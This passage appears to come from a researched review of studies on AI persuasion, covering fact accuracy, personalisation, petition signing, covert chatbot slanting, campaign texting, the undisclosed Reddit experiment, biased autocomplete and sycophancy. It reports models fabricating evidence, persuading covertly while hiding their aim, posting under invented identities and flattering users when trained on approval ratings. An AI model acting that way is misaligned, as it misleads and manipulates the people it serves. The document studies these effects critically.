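The changes that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and an automated fact-checker rated 62% of them accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than ten, and the fact-checker rated 78% of them accurate. By rough calculation, the model made twice as many accurate claims per conversation when instructed to use facts, and more than four times as many inaccurate ones.

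GPT-4.5 showed a similar drop, from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. These figures depend on the automated checker, but its ratings correlated strongly (0.84) with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages.

One plausible cause of the lower accuracy is that a model runs out of well-established facts. The instructions asked for information new to the listener and specific studies to support it, which are the kinds of details language models are most likely to invent. But the trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy doesn't always hold. Training the open models on earlier persuasive conversations raised their accuracy by almost 5 percentage points without making them more or less persuasive. The reward model lowered accuracy by only about 2 points.

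The models' persuasiveness doesn't seem to come from their false claims. In one condition, the researchers told Llama 3.1 to make up evidence whenever that would be more persuasive than the truth. This didn't make it more persuasive, but the test was weak because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Better evidence comes from comparing all the conditions: for a given total number of claims, conditions with more false claims were no more persuasive.

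In the later contest with human persuaders, being false also did not seem to make claims less persuasive. A developer who rewards a model only for changing minds is therefore not training it to check its facts.

To estimate how persuasive an AI system could be made, Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations whose combination of AI model, training, instructions and personal data was predicted to be most persuasive. These conversations moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conversations, and by 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. They contained 22.5 claims on average, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, across all conversations.

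### What personal data add

The same experiments tested three ways of using personal data. In the simplest, the researchers told the model how strongly the participant agreed with the position and gave it the participant's written reasons. In the second, they trained models on persuasive conversations, about half of which came with this information and nine other facts, including the person's age, party, education and trust in AI. In the third, they gave the reward model all of this information when it was choosing among the drafts.

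On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), or about 5% of the effect without it. None of the three methods added more than a point.

This comparison is narrower than it sounds, because the models without personal data could still read everything the participant wrote during the conversation. If a participant mentions that their mother waited nine hours in hospital, for example, the model can use that detail to choose an argument about health spending. The experiment therefore measured how much more persuasive a model becomes when it has personal data in addition to the conversation. It did not measure how much a model gains from adapting to what people say.

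Other researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about whether tailoring makes messages more persuasive. In 2024, Sandra Matz and others reported that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles were more influential than unmatched ones. Francesco Salvi and others found in 2025 that GPT-4 was especially effective in online debates when it had personal facts about its opponent. But Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts found in 2024 that tailoring GPT-4's political messages to their readers gave no clear advantage. Lisa Argyle and others found in 2025 that neither tailored nor interactive messages did much better than a single generic one.

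Sample size may explain part of the disagreement. If opinions after a conversation have a standard deviation of 15 points, adjusted for starting opinions, a study needs about 19,000 people per group for the usual 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.43 points. A much smaller study will usually miss a gain this small. If it does detect one, it will greatly overestimate it, because only large differences are statistically significant in small samples. This could reconcile most of the null results with the *Levers* experiments, but it would also mean that some of the larger gains were partly luck.

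Another possibility is that tailoring adds little because people respond to the same arguments. Suppose half the public moves 10 points after hearing an economic argument and 6 after a moral one, while the other half does the reverse. A model that always uses the economic argument moves people by 8 points on average, and one that always picks the more effective argument for each person moves them by 10. If the model's information lets it pick correctly only 60% of the time, the average is 8.4 points (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6), which is 0.4 more than always using the economic argument.

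If people hardly differed, moving 8.4 points after the better argument and 7.6 after the worse, a model with perfect information would gain about as much. We therefore can't tell from the measured gain whether people are alike or models are bad at telling them apart. Hackenburg and colleagues take their result as support for theories in which people differ little, but it supports those theories only if the models used the information well. The earlier tests of digital twins give some reason to doubt that they did, since personal data added little to predictions of how someone would react to a new situation.

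Poor data is a less convincing explanation for these experiments, because a person's own reasons for holding an opinion are close to the most useful thing a persuader could know, and certainly more useful than their age. However, no participant had talked to the model for months or given it access to their email.

Models can sometimes use what they know about a listener. In the persuasion game described at the start, o3 did far better against the bot when it could see the bot's information and preferences. But the bot chose strictly according to its preferences, so a persuader who knew them could work out exactly which facts to disclose. Real listeners seldom have such well-defined preferences about issues like tuition fees or green belt land.

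The remaining explanation is that the benefit depends on the subject. Facts about a policy are relevant to everyone who has to judge it, whereas choosing a holiday or a phone is largely a matter of taste. Knowing the reader's tastes may therefore help more in advertising for consumer products, which Matz and her colleagues included in their research. This is a reasonable guess, but testing it would require a large experiment using the same personal data and model for both policies and products.

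### Changing opinions and getting people to act

All these results concern what people say they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the same methods lead people to act. In two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, models tried to persuade participants to sign a real petition on subjects like nuclear disarmament, voting reform or the treatment of mother pigs. To sign, they had to go to a separate page, enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates. The researchers counted only people who completed every step.

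Talking to the persuasive model raised the share of participants who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with talking to a model about something unrelated. In the first experiment, participants also gave 8 pence more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition. In a further test, the researchers asked participants to click up to 100 times to raise money for it. The model had a small effect in this test, which was no longer significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.

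The instructions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The second experiment compared eight strategies:

- Facts about the issue were among the best ways to increase support for the petition, but the worst way to get people to sign it, raising signatures by 16.2 percentage points.
- Helping people form a definite plan for when and how to act raised signatures by 21.2 points.
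- Leading people through a series of increasingly specific commitments raised them by 20.6 points.
- Letting the model combine all the methods raised them by 23.7 points.

How much participants felt they had learned showed the same pattern. Across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, it correlated at 0.87 with the change in support but at −0.15 with the change in signatures.

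Hackenburg and colleagues also correlated the effects on support with the effects on signing, and found correlations of only 0.05 across the 15 combinations and 0.18 across the eight strategies. This is weaker evidence that the two effects are unrelated than the abstract suggests. With 15 data points, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight the range is wider still. The strategies also differed little in their effect on signatures, with the worst achieving more than two-thirds of the effect of the best, which makes any correlation harder to detect.

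The stronger evidence is that opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the increase in signatures came mainly from people who already had. Someone who has wanted voting reform for years doesn't need another fact about it, but may never have got round to signing anything. Political scientists call getting existing supporters to act "mobilisation", as distinct from persuasion.

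Some kinds of information can still move people to act. The model that raised more money than the canvassers had instructions to explain what a gift would achieve, so facts about what an action accomplishes may work where facts about the issue do not. Both kinds of action were small, however, and the results may not apply to spending a Saturday campaigning or changing a vote.

### The individual and the average listener

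These experiments weaken the view that AI would become powerfully persuasive mainly by understanding the individual. Personal data added about 5% to a model's effect, while a paragraph of instructions that anyone could type added 27%. Using a reward model to predict reactions also helped, but for commercial models it added little more than personal data did. Altman's forecast of superhuman persuasion is still consistent with these results, because it doesn't depend on the model knowing the person it is talking to.

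Knowledge of individuals may matter more for choosing whom to talk to than for choosing what to say. Suppose half the public support a petition, and a conversation gets 30% of supporters to sign it but only 5% of everyone else. A thousand conversations with randomly chosen people would produce 175 signatures, while a thousand with supporters would produce 300, or 71% more. This requires knowing only whether each person is a supporter, which many campaigns already know.

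None of these experiments tested a model that had talked with someone for a year. Such a model might know which arguments had failed before, or notice when the person was tired or worried. It might also have gained the person's trust, and the small effect of a one-page profile on a nine-minute conversation is very weak evidence of how much that trust would increase the model's influence.

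## Does the influence occur outside experiments?

The persuasion experiments described so far all had an audience that had agreed to listen. A campaign has to find its own. In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller described persuasion as two steps, which separates this problem from that of having a good argument. A person must first receive a message, which means coming across it and taking in what it says. Only then can the person accept or reject it. So

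P(change of mind) = P(receive) × P(accept, once received).

Zaller also argued that interest in politics affects the two steps in opposite ways. People who follow politics closely receive most messages but know plenty of reasons to reject them. People who ignore politics might accept many messages but seldom come across any. Some invented figures show what follows:

| Interest in politics | Receive the message | Accept it, once received | Change their minds in ordinary life | Change their minds in a paid experiment |
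|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 5% | 4.5% | 5% |
| Medium | 50% | 30% | 15% | 30% |
| Low | 10% | 60% | 6% | 60% |

In a paid experiment, nearly everyone in all three groups receives the message, because participants have to go through the conversation to finish the survey. If the groups are the same size, the message changes the minds of 8.5% of people in ordinary life and about 32% in the experiment. The experiment also makes people who ignore politics look easiest to persuade, when a real campaign would gain most from the middle group.

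### Eight weeks of covert argument

Users open chatbots by choice, which might avoid this problem. The best test so far is a preregistered field experiment with 3,160 participants, described in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026). One group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a particular economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the user's existing view without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

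Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. The share of supporters changed by 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. By rough calculation, three groups of about a thousand people are probably too small to distinguish an effect of 0.034 from zero, but they are large enough to rule out an effect near 0.36.

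A likely reason for the difference is that the subject rarely came up. People who open a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet or plan a meal give it their attention, but not to discuss economic policy. The average effect would be about the same if 9% of participants had the equivalent of a full persuasive conversation and the rest had nothing, or if everyone heard a few remarks and barely changed their minds. The two cases would have much the same effect on an election, but if the chatbot raised the subject itself, its influence would increase a great deal in the first case and perhaps very little in the second.

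The comparison also somewhat favours the open conversation because it came at the end. Its effect was probably fresh when the researchers measured it, whereas the effect of anything the covert chatbot said in the second week had more than a month to fade. But even if only a third of the open conversation's effect had survived, it would have been more than three times the covert chatbot's.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots cannot force their users into openly persuasive conversations. That seems right for a campaign promoting one policy, but it is less clear for users who ask a chatbot how they should vote, because they start the political conversation themselves. The experiment also covered only one policy and tried to reverse opinions that people already had. A chatbot might have more effect if it slanted its answers on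 dozens of subjects, brought up politics more often, argued harder, or talked to users who had no opinion yet.

Even an effect of one percentage point can matter. If 20 million voters used a chatbot and the effect was real, it would change the position of 200,000 of them. Only the company that runs the chatbot, or someone who had secretly altered it, could attempt this, and they would have to hide the slant from all 20 million users. Most campaigns can argue openly, but they first have to get voters to reply.

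### Three million text messages

Several campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections used language models to hold text conversations with voters. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, the campaign loads the system with its speeches, press releases and website, and the system sends each voter an opening text. If the voter replies, the model continues the conversation using only the approved material. One supplier, Convos.ai, then scores each voter from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to work on the campaign). The campaign receives the score and can read the conversation.

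Marty Santalucia, a partner at the Democratic firm Vector Political, told CBS News that his firm had sent over 3 million texts, which led to over 35,000 conversations. That is about 1.2% of the texts. The campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, had about 400 conversations from 23,000 texts, or 1.7%.

At these rates, even very persuasive conversations change opinions little on average. The AI that beat the debaters and canvassers moved opinions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. If each of Vector's conversations had moved a voter that far, the average shift would have been only about 0.15 points per text sent. The real figure was probably lower, since people who answer a campaign's text may already support the candidate, and many will have stopped after a message or two.

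According to Santalucia, between 10% and 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for at least an hour. An hour is more than four times as long as the typical conversation in the contest with debaters, though Tadepalli treats the result as a sign of weakness. An exchange of texts can include long pauses, so these people may have spent less than an hour in discussion. For Vector, that would still mean 3,500 to 7,000 people were willing to stay in a conversation with a campaign's chatbot for that long.

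Vector may also have chosen the wrong method for changing their minds. Santalucia said the firm had trained its AI in deep canvassing, which relies on patient listening. In the experiments by Hackenburg and others, that method did worse than a simple instruction to persuade, and presenting facts worked best. But a stranger who opens with a list of statistics may get no reply. The experiments could not measure this because their participants had already agreed to talk.

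Listening also gives a campaign information, which may be more useful to it than persuasion. In one conversation that Santalucia watched, a woman told the agent about coming to terms with her parents' racism and said she had never told anyone before. The agent had identified itself at the start as a "digital assistant", but she may not have realised that people working for a campaign could read what she wrote. Parsi's team told voters they were texting with a chatbot and used the conversations to decide whom to telephone. Parsi himself called many of the voters the system had rated as strongly opposed to him.

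None of these figures measures how many votes the conversations changed. To find out, a campaign would have to leave a random group of voters uncontacted and later compare their opinions or turnout with those of the voters it texted. Campaigns have tested door-to-door canvassing this way for decades, and nothing about the technology prevents them from testing these conversations too.

### The price of a persuaded voter

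A low reply rate matters less if contacting people is cheap. To show how cheap persuasion has become, Simon cites an estimate from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025). Chen and colleagues set out to include both of Zaller's steps, and first measured acceptance in two experiments with 10,417 Americans. One experiment compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet, arguing that immigrants without legal status should qualify for lower tuition at state colleges, with a three-minute video of a teacher telling his own story. The other compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues.

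The models were about as persuasive as the videos. In the first experiment, both raised support for the tuition policy by about 13 percentage points, and more than half of each effect remained after five weeks, measured on a broader index of opinions about immigration. Because people accepted the two kinds of message about equally, the difference in cost depended on the price of reaching people. Chen and colleagues combined these results with real-world costs in a simulation and estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

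That estimate is probably too high for current models. In the 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, newer chatbots persuaded about 50% more people than an advertisement about the same tuition policy. If conversations cost the same as before but now persuade 50% more people, the cost per persuaded voter falls by a third, to between about $32 and $49.

The number of people a campaign can text limits how many voters it can win over, even when the price per voter is low. If 13 in every 100 conversations win a supporter, a campaign needs about 770,000 conversations to win 100,000 new supporters. At Vector's reply rate, it would have to send about 66 million texts to start that many conversations, and no state has that many people. By contrast, a television advertiser who wants to reach more people can usually buy more slots. Chen and colleagues also found traditional methods much easier to expand.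 They concluded that chatbots did not yet pose a substantial threat, but expected the risk to grow as more people used them.

### Telephone calls and unwelcome callers

Chatbots that can speak could also phone voters. In *The Sound of Persuasion*, about 4,300 Americans talked by phone with lifelike AI agents that tried to change their minds on a political topic. According to the Russian newspaper Век's account of the study, *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), researchers from Brigham Young University and Purdue University used GPT-4o. In a call of two to three minutes, the model asked for the person's view on either defence spending or aid to the poor, then gave several arguments for the opposite view.

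The researchers mainly wanted to know whether a man's voice would be more persuasive than a woman's, so they assigned one of 14 synthetic voices at random. They found no significant difference. Opinions did move towards the position the AI argued for, and moved further on defence than on aid to the poor. Women changed their minds more than men, but sex was not randomly assigned, so another difference between the two groups may explain this.

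The calls were far shorter than most of the typed conversations in earlier experiments, so they are a better guide to what a voter might tolerate. But the researchers had told participants beforehand that they would be talking to an AI. The experiment therefore shows that a spoken argument can work, but not how many people would stay on the line if a campaign's AI called them unexpectedly.

Many people would at least resent it. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people each in the United States and the United Kingdom to judge a campaign's plan to contact them about an issue they considered important. The descriptions varied in whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade people, and whether it used a human campaigner or an AI chatbot.

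When the plan involved a chatbot, people in both countries found it less acceptable, less beneficial and more of a threat to their freedom to form their own opinions. They also trusted the organisation behind it less and were more inclined to avoid its campaigns in future. An open intention to persuade had the same five effects.

The results were less consistent for the sixth question, about whether people would be willing to take part. Persuasive intent reduced willingness in the UK but not clearly in the US, and the use of AI didn't clearly reduce it in either country. A campaign may therefore lose goodwill through disapproval without losing many replies. However, all the answers were about contact that people only imagined, and ignoring a real text takes less effort than turning down an invitation in a survey. Jessica Alter, co-founder of the Democratic-aligned group Tech for Campaigns,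 told CBS News that some voters would rather talk to a chatbot than to an organiser at the door.

Telling people the purpose of a conversation can also weaken the second step, acceptance. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot contacted people on behalf of "a campaign promoting this policy". Some participants were told only that they were talking to an AI. Others also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and an order to conceal its goal. Disclosing the intent to persuade made the chatbot less persuasive.

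Knowing that the persuader is a machine seems to matter less. In their first experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude introduce itself as a human to some people and as an AI to others, and the effect was the same. Disclosing the intent to persuade doesn't remove the whole effect either, because voters in the American, Canadian and Polish experiments knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them and their opinions still shifted. The instructions shown in the disclosure experiment also revealed a plan to hide something, which would make most people wary of any speaker, human or AI.

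### What the midterm results can show

Campaigns spent far more on AI-generated advertisements than on chatbots. Spending on the advertisements rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to over $187 million in 2026, according to Erika Fowler, co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising (CNA, *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*). More than 90% of the spending supported Republicans. Many of the advertisements were deliberately absurd. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (NHPR, 2026) describes one that showed the Michigan Democrat Abdul El-Sayed and his allies hiding inside a Trojan horse draped in a banner that read "DEFINITELY NOT COMMUNISM". El-Sayed won his Senate race, and the Democrats won the midterms by a wide margin.

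Tadepalli takes the results as evidence that AI persuasion doesn't work outside experiments. He argues that if it did, voters would have swung late towards the side that used it more, and the polls would have missed part of the swing. Republicans paid for most of the AI advertisements, so they should have beaten their polls. But the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

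This inference has several weaknesses. The most basic is that the advertisements used AI to make pictures and video, which isn't the ability in question. The failure of an advertisement with a cartoon horse is almost no evidence about a language model that answers a voter's objections with two dozen facts. Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, told NHPR that the advertisements that work are often true stories told by real people. That criticism would apply equally to an absurd advertisement made with actors.

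The election result is very weak evidence about whether chatbot conversations win votes, because the numbers are far too small. Applied to chatbots, Tadepalli's reasoning would suggest the opposite conclusion, that they worked, since the campaign users CBS News interviewed were largely Democrats, and Democrats beat their polls. But even if 13 in every 100 of Vector's conversations had won a vote, that would be about 4,600 votes nationwide, in a type of election in which more than 100 million Americans have recently voted. Other firms also ran chatbots, but they would have needed to hold hundreds of times as many conversations as Vector did for the effect to reach even one percentage point.

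Polls are a poor baseline in any case. An advertisement that won people over in September would already have affected the polls in October, so only persuasion in the last few days could appear as a polling error. Errors of several points also happen without AI, when one party's supporters are less willing to answer surveys or when pollsters misjudge who will vote. Nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements. They might have lost by more, or by less if voters found the advertisements manipulative.

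The results are evidence against the extreme forecast that any campaign that bought AI could use it to win an election. But they are consistent both with AI persuasion having no effect and with it working on the few people it reaches. A campaign that randomly assigned even a few thousand voters to receive its chatbot's texts would learn more about the chatbot's effect than anyone can learn from the national vote.

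### Covert influence operations

Foreign governments also try to influence elections, usually through networks of fake accounts, and language models let them write more posts at lower cost. The evidence suggests that these posts, too, reach few readers. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, examined three China-linked groups of accounts that were active on X before the midterms. CNA reports that most of the attention they attracted came from within their own circles.

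OpenAI found much the same in its first report on influence operations, in 2024. Tadepalli recounts that OpenAI applied the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads, to five operations that had used its models. The scale runs from level 1, where posts stay within one community on one platform, to level 6, where they provoke a government response or a call to violence. None of the five scored above 2. Some operators got no replies to their posts, so they had ChatGPT write some.

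Models improved in the more than two years between that report and the midterms, but these operations had lacked an audience rather than good writing. A new account has no followers, the platform's ranking system has no basis for promoting it, and users have no reason to notice it. Better posts don't solve that problem, but better models might help indirectly if operators use them to run hundreds of believable accounts for months until they gather an audience.

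Known operations are also a biased sample. A developer can report only the users it catches on its own service, so its records won't include an operator who runs an open model on private computers. CNA quotes the political scientist Chong Ja Ian as cautioning that some interference may have gone unnoticed or come to light only much later. Undetected operations may be more skilful than detected ones. However, an operation that reached millions of people would be harder to hide than one that reached nobody, so the lack of known successes is some evidence that large successes are rare.

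### An undisclosed experiment on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their view. Starting in late 2024, a team from the University of Zurich spent about four months posting more than 1,700 comments there, all written by language models, without disclosing this. For some comments, another model first guessed the original poster's age, sex, politics and other traits from their earlier posts.

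The team claimed in a draft paper that the AI comments had earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human comments. If that is correct, it is the strongest sign so far that models can persuade people who haven't signed up for a study. The result fits Zaller's model well, because the first step in that model is receiving the message, and the forum's users want to hear the other side and read the replies.

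But the experiment was a serious breach of research ethics. The people whose views the team tried to change had not agreed to take part, and the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. The model wrote some comments under false identities, including those of a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. The team also falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent. The moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended, and made it public in April 2025. The university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

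The data are therefore unreviewed, and they would be hard to interpret even if they had been reviewed. The human comments used for comparison came from whoever happened to reply, including people who put in little effort. A delta may mark only a small concession, and nobody checked whether the new opinion lasted a week. The forum's users are also unusual in inviting disagreement. The invented identities are the most serious problem, because a reader who gave a delta to a supposed rape victim may have been responding to the invented testimony rather than the argument.

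## Influence without an attempt to persuade: suggestion, agreement and attachment

In most of the experiments described so far, somebody told a model to change people's minds. Carroll and colleagues argue that a system can also influence people when nobody has asked it to. This could happen in at least three ways. A writing tool may suggest an opinion to someone who is still deciding what to say. A chatbot may tell users they are right when they aren't. And people may become so attached to a chatbot that they rely on it instead of on other people.

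### Suggestions while writing

Many email programs and word processors offer to finish the user's sentences. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested whether such a tool can change what people think. They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences about whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote unaided. The others had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested a continuation whenever they paused, which they could accept word by word. For half of these people, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society, and for the other half that it is bad.

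Afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided. The critical assistant moved opinions about as far in the other direction, and both effects were around 0.2 standard deviations. Participants also argued in line with their assistant's slant in their posts, and laziness explains only part of that. They wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, and the slant still showed in the posts of people who spent four to six minutes writing.

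Few participants noticed the slant. Even when the assistant contradicted their own view, only 30% thought its suggestions were unbalanced. Jakesch and colleagues call this influence "latent persuasion", because a model may favour an opinion by accident, without its users or developers knowing. In the experiment, however, the slant was deliberate and strong, so the results show the effect a slanted assistant can have but don't measure how slanted ordinary assistants are.

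Some of the same researchers ran a larger study, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes its two experiments, in which Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and others tested 2,582 people. In the first, participants wrote about standardised tests in education. Some wrote unaided, some had an assistant that favoured the tests, and some read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing.

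The assistant moved opinions by almost half a point on a five-point scale, or about 12% of the scale's range. This is close to the 13 points in 100 by which AI persuaders moved opinions on policy in 14-minute conversations. The comparison is rough because the subjects and scales differed, but the effect is not trivial. The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the assistant, so new information can't fully explain the change.

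Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggested words. These people may have differed from the rest to begin with. But in the 2023 study, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions, and that difference would make the people who accepted none look less persuaded than they were.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded people's opinions weeks before the writing task. According to UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*, the assistant leaned left on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and right on fracking and votes for convicted felons. People's opinions moved towards its position, while the control group's didn't.

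Warning people that the assistant was biased, either before or after they wrote, made no difference. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* likens the warning to the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Writers can't tell from such a general warning which suggestions to distrust, whereas the chatbot that became less persuasive in the previous section had shown people the position it would argue for. About three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

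Williams-Ceci offers three possible explanations. People may adjust their opinion to match what they have just written, they may infer their opinion from it, or the assistant's arguments may be the easiest to recall. Any of these could happen even if people don't accept the suggestions, since a suggestion can influence what they write in their own words. The researchers didn't test whether the shift lasts. The effect of persuasive conversations had mostly faded after ten months, and this shift may fade too.

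A writing assistant's suggestions always concern whatever the user is writing about, whereas the covert chatbot in the previous section could influence people only when its subject came up. AI can also influence people without presenting an argument. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. When it differed from theirs, they changed their minds about a third of the time.

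### How users' ratings reward agreement

Agreeing with a person can make them surer of their opinion without changing it. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it agrees with or flatters its users at the expense of accuracy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes such models as exploiting quirks in human raters instead of giving better answers.

In April 2025, OpenAI mistakenly released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o. It finished rolling out the update on Friday the 25th, realised by Sunday that something was wrong, and began withdrawing the update on Monday. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

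OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.6 and 0.9. If users' ratings make up 20% of the total, the candid reply scores higher, 0.76 to 0.66. If they make up half, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70. The model starts learning flattery once users' ratings make up more than 40% of the total, even if the replies and their scores on each signal stay the same.

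OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and the model did well on its other automated tests. A small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but the trial measured their ratings, their preferences between replies and how much they used the model, so it partly measured the same approval that training had just increased. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

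This is the best-known real case of approval training going wrong, but it isn't a controlled experiment, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment. Some sycophancy may be intentional. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft manager, claimed developers deliberately trained models to be sycophantic after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personality.

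### How often models take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared how often 11 models and people endorsed a user's actions when answering the same questions. The models endorsed users 49% more often than people did, according to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), which describes the version of the paper published in *Science*.

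That wording understates the gap, because the figure seems to be a difference in percentage points. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's actions 39% of the time. The models averaged 47 points higher, at about 86%, which is more than twice the human rate.

However, these percentages leave out replies that took no explicit side. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 replies clearly endorsed or criticised the user. Cheng and colleagues also counted the excluded replies in various ways and report that models still endorsed users far more than people did.

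A second test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had blamed the poster, but on average the models cleared the poster in 51% of them. One poster had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were meant to take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o praised the poster's intention to clean up.

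The 51% figure is weaker evidence of flattery than it looks, because every post in the test had the same correct answer. Any error therefore counted as siding with the user, and a model answering at random would have scored about 50%. Tests on posts whose writers the forum had judged not at fault would show whether models also wrongly side against users. Scores ranged from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen, which suggests that developers can influence this behaviour. According to Stanford, the researchers also made a model more critical just by having it start its answer with "wait a minute".

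Cheng and colleagues tested the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, between March and August 2025. Developers have since replaced those two several times, so the percentages shouldn't be read as a measurement of current systems.

### What flattering advice does to people

Cheng and her colleagues also tested how such advice affects the people who receive it. Fortune (2026) reports that 1,605 participants imagined they had written one of the Reddit posts and read an AI's reply, while another 800 discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants were randomly assigned to an AI that took their side or one that didn't.

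People whose AI took their side were surer that they had been right. The difference was about one point on a seven-point scale in conversations about real conflicts, and about two points in the imagined cases that the 2025 paper reports. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 10% in the real conflicts and 28% in the imagined ones. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants with the critical AI apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those with the flattering one, according to The Decoder.

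One possible reason is that the flattering AI was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. An adviser can mislead someone by such omissions without saying anything false, like the persuader in the game described at the start.

It is less clear how much of the harm comes from flattery, because the other chatbot wasn't neutral. In the conversations about real conflicts, the researchers had told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment therefore measured the difference between approval and condemnation. If people would have rated themselves 4 out of 7 without any advice, a one-point difference could mean that flattery raised the rating to 5 or that criticism lowered it to 3.

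The researchers had asked for ambiguous real conflicts, so nobody knew who had been right, and some people who refused to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The imagined cases avoid this problem because the forum had already blamed the person who posted, but the participants had no real relationship to repair. A third group that received no advice would have helped in both studies. Neutral advice would be harder to arrange because, as The Decoder notes, people often take a neutral reply as approval.

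Participants rated the flattering AI's replies about 9% higher in quality than the other AI's, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They described both AIs as objective equally often. Models rarely tell users outright that they are right. One user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. When he asked about it, the model answered that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. Such a reply can sound like careful analysis to someone hoping for an outside opinion.

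The Decoder reports that telling participants whether a reply came from a person or an AI didn't change its effect, and neither did a colder, more machine-like style. Neither measure tells users that the adviser would have approved of almost anything. If they recognised this, they would presumably discount such praise, as they do a salesman's compliments.

### Emotional reliance

Attachment to a chatbot affects how often someone hears from it and how much they trust it, though it isn't itself a change of opinion. It may also leave them with fewer friends who would disagree. Cheng and colleagues cite surveys in which 30% of teenagers said they had "serious conversations" with an AI instead of people, and nearly half of respondents under 30 had used one for relationship advice.

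*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 people who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot over four weeks, about 11 per person per day. The researchers measured loneliness, how much participants socialised with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use", meaning use that resembles an addiction.

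The researchers randomly assigned participants to a text or voice version of the chatbot, and also varied what they were supposed to talk about. But participants chose how much to use it, and those who used it more had worse outcomes whichever version they had.

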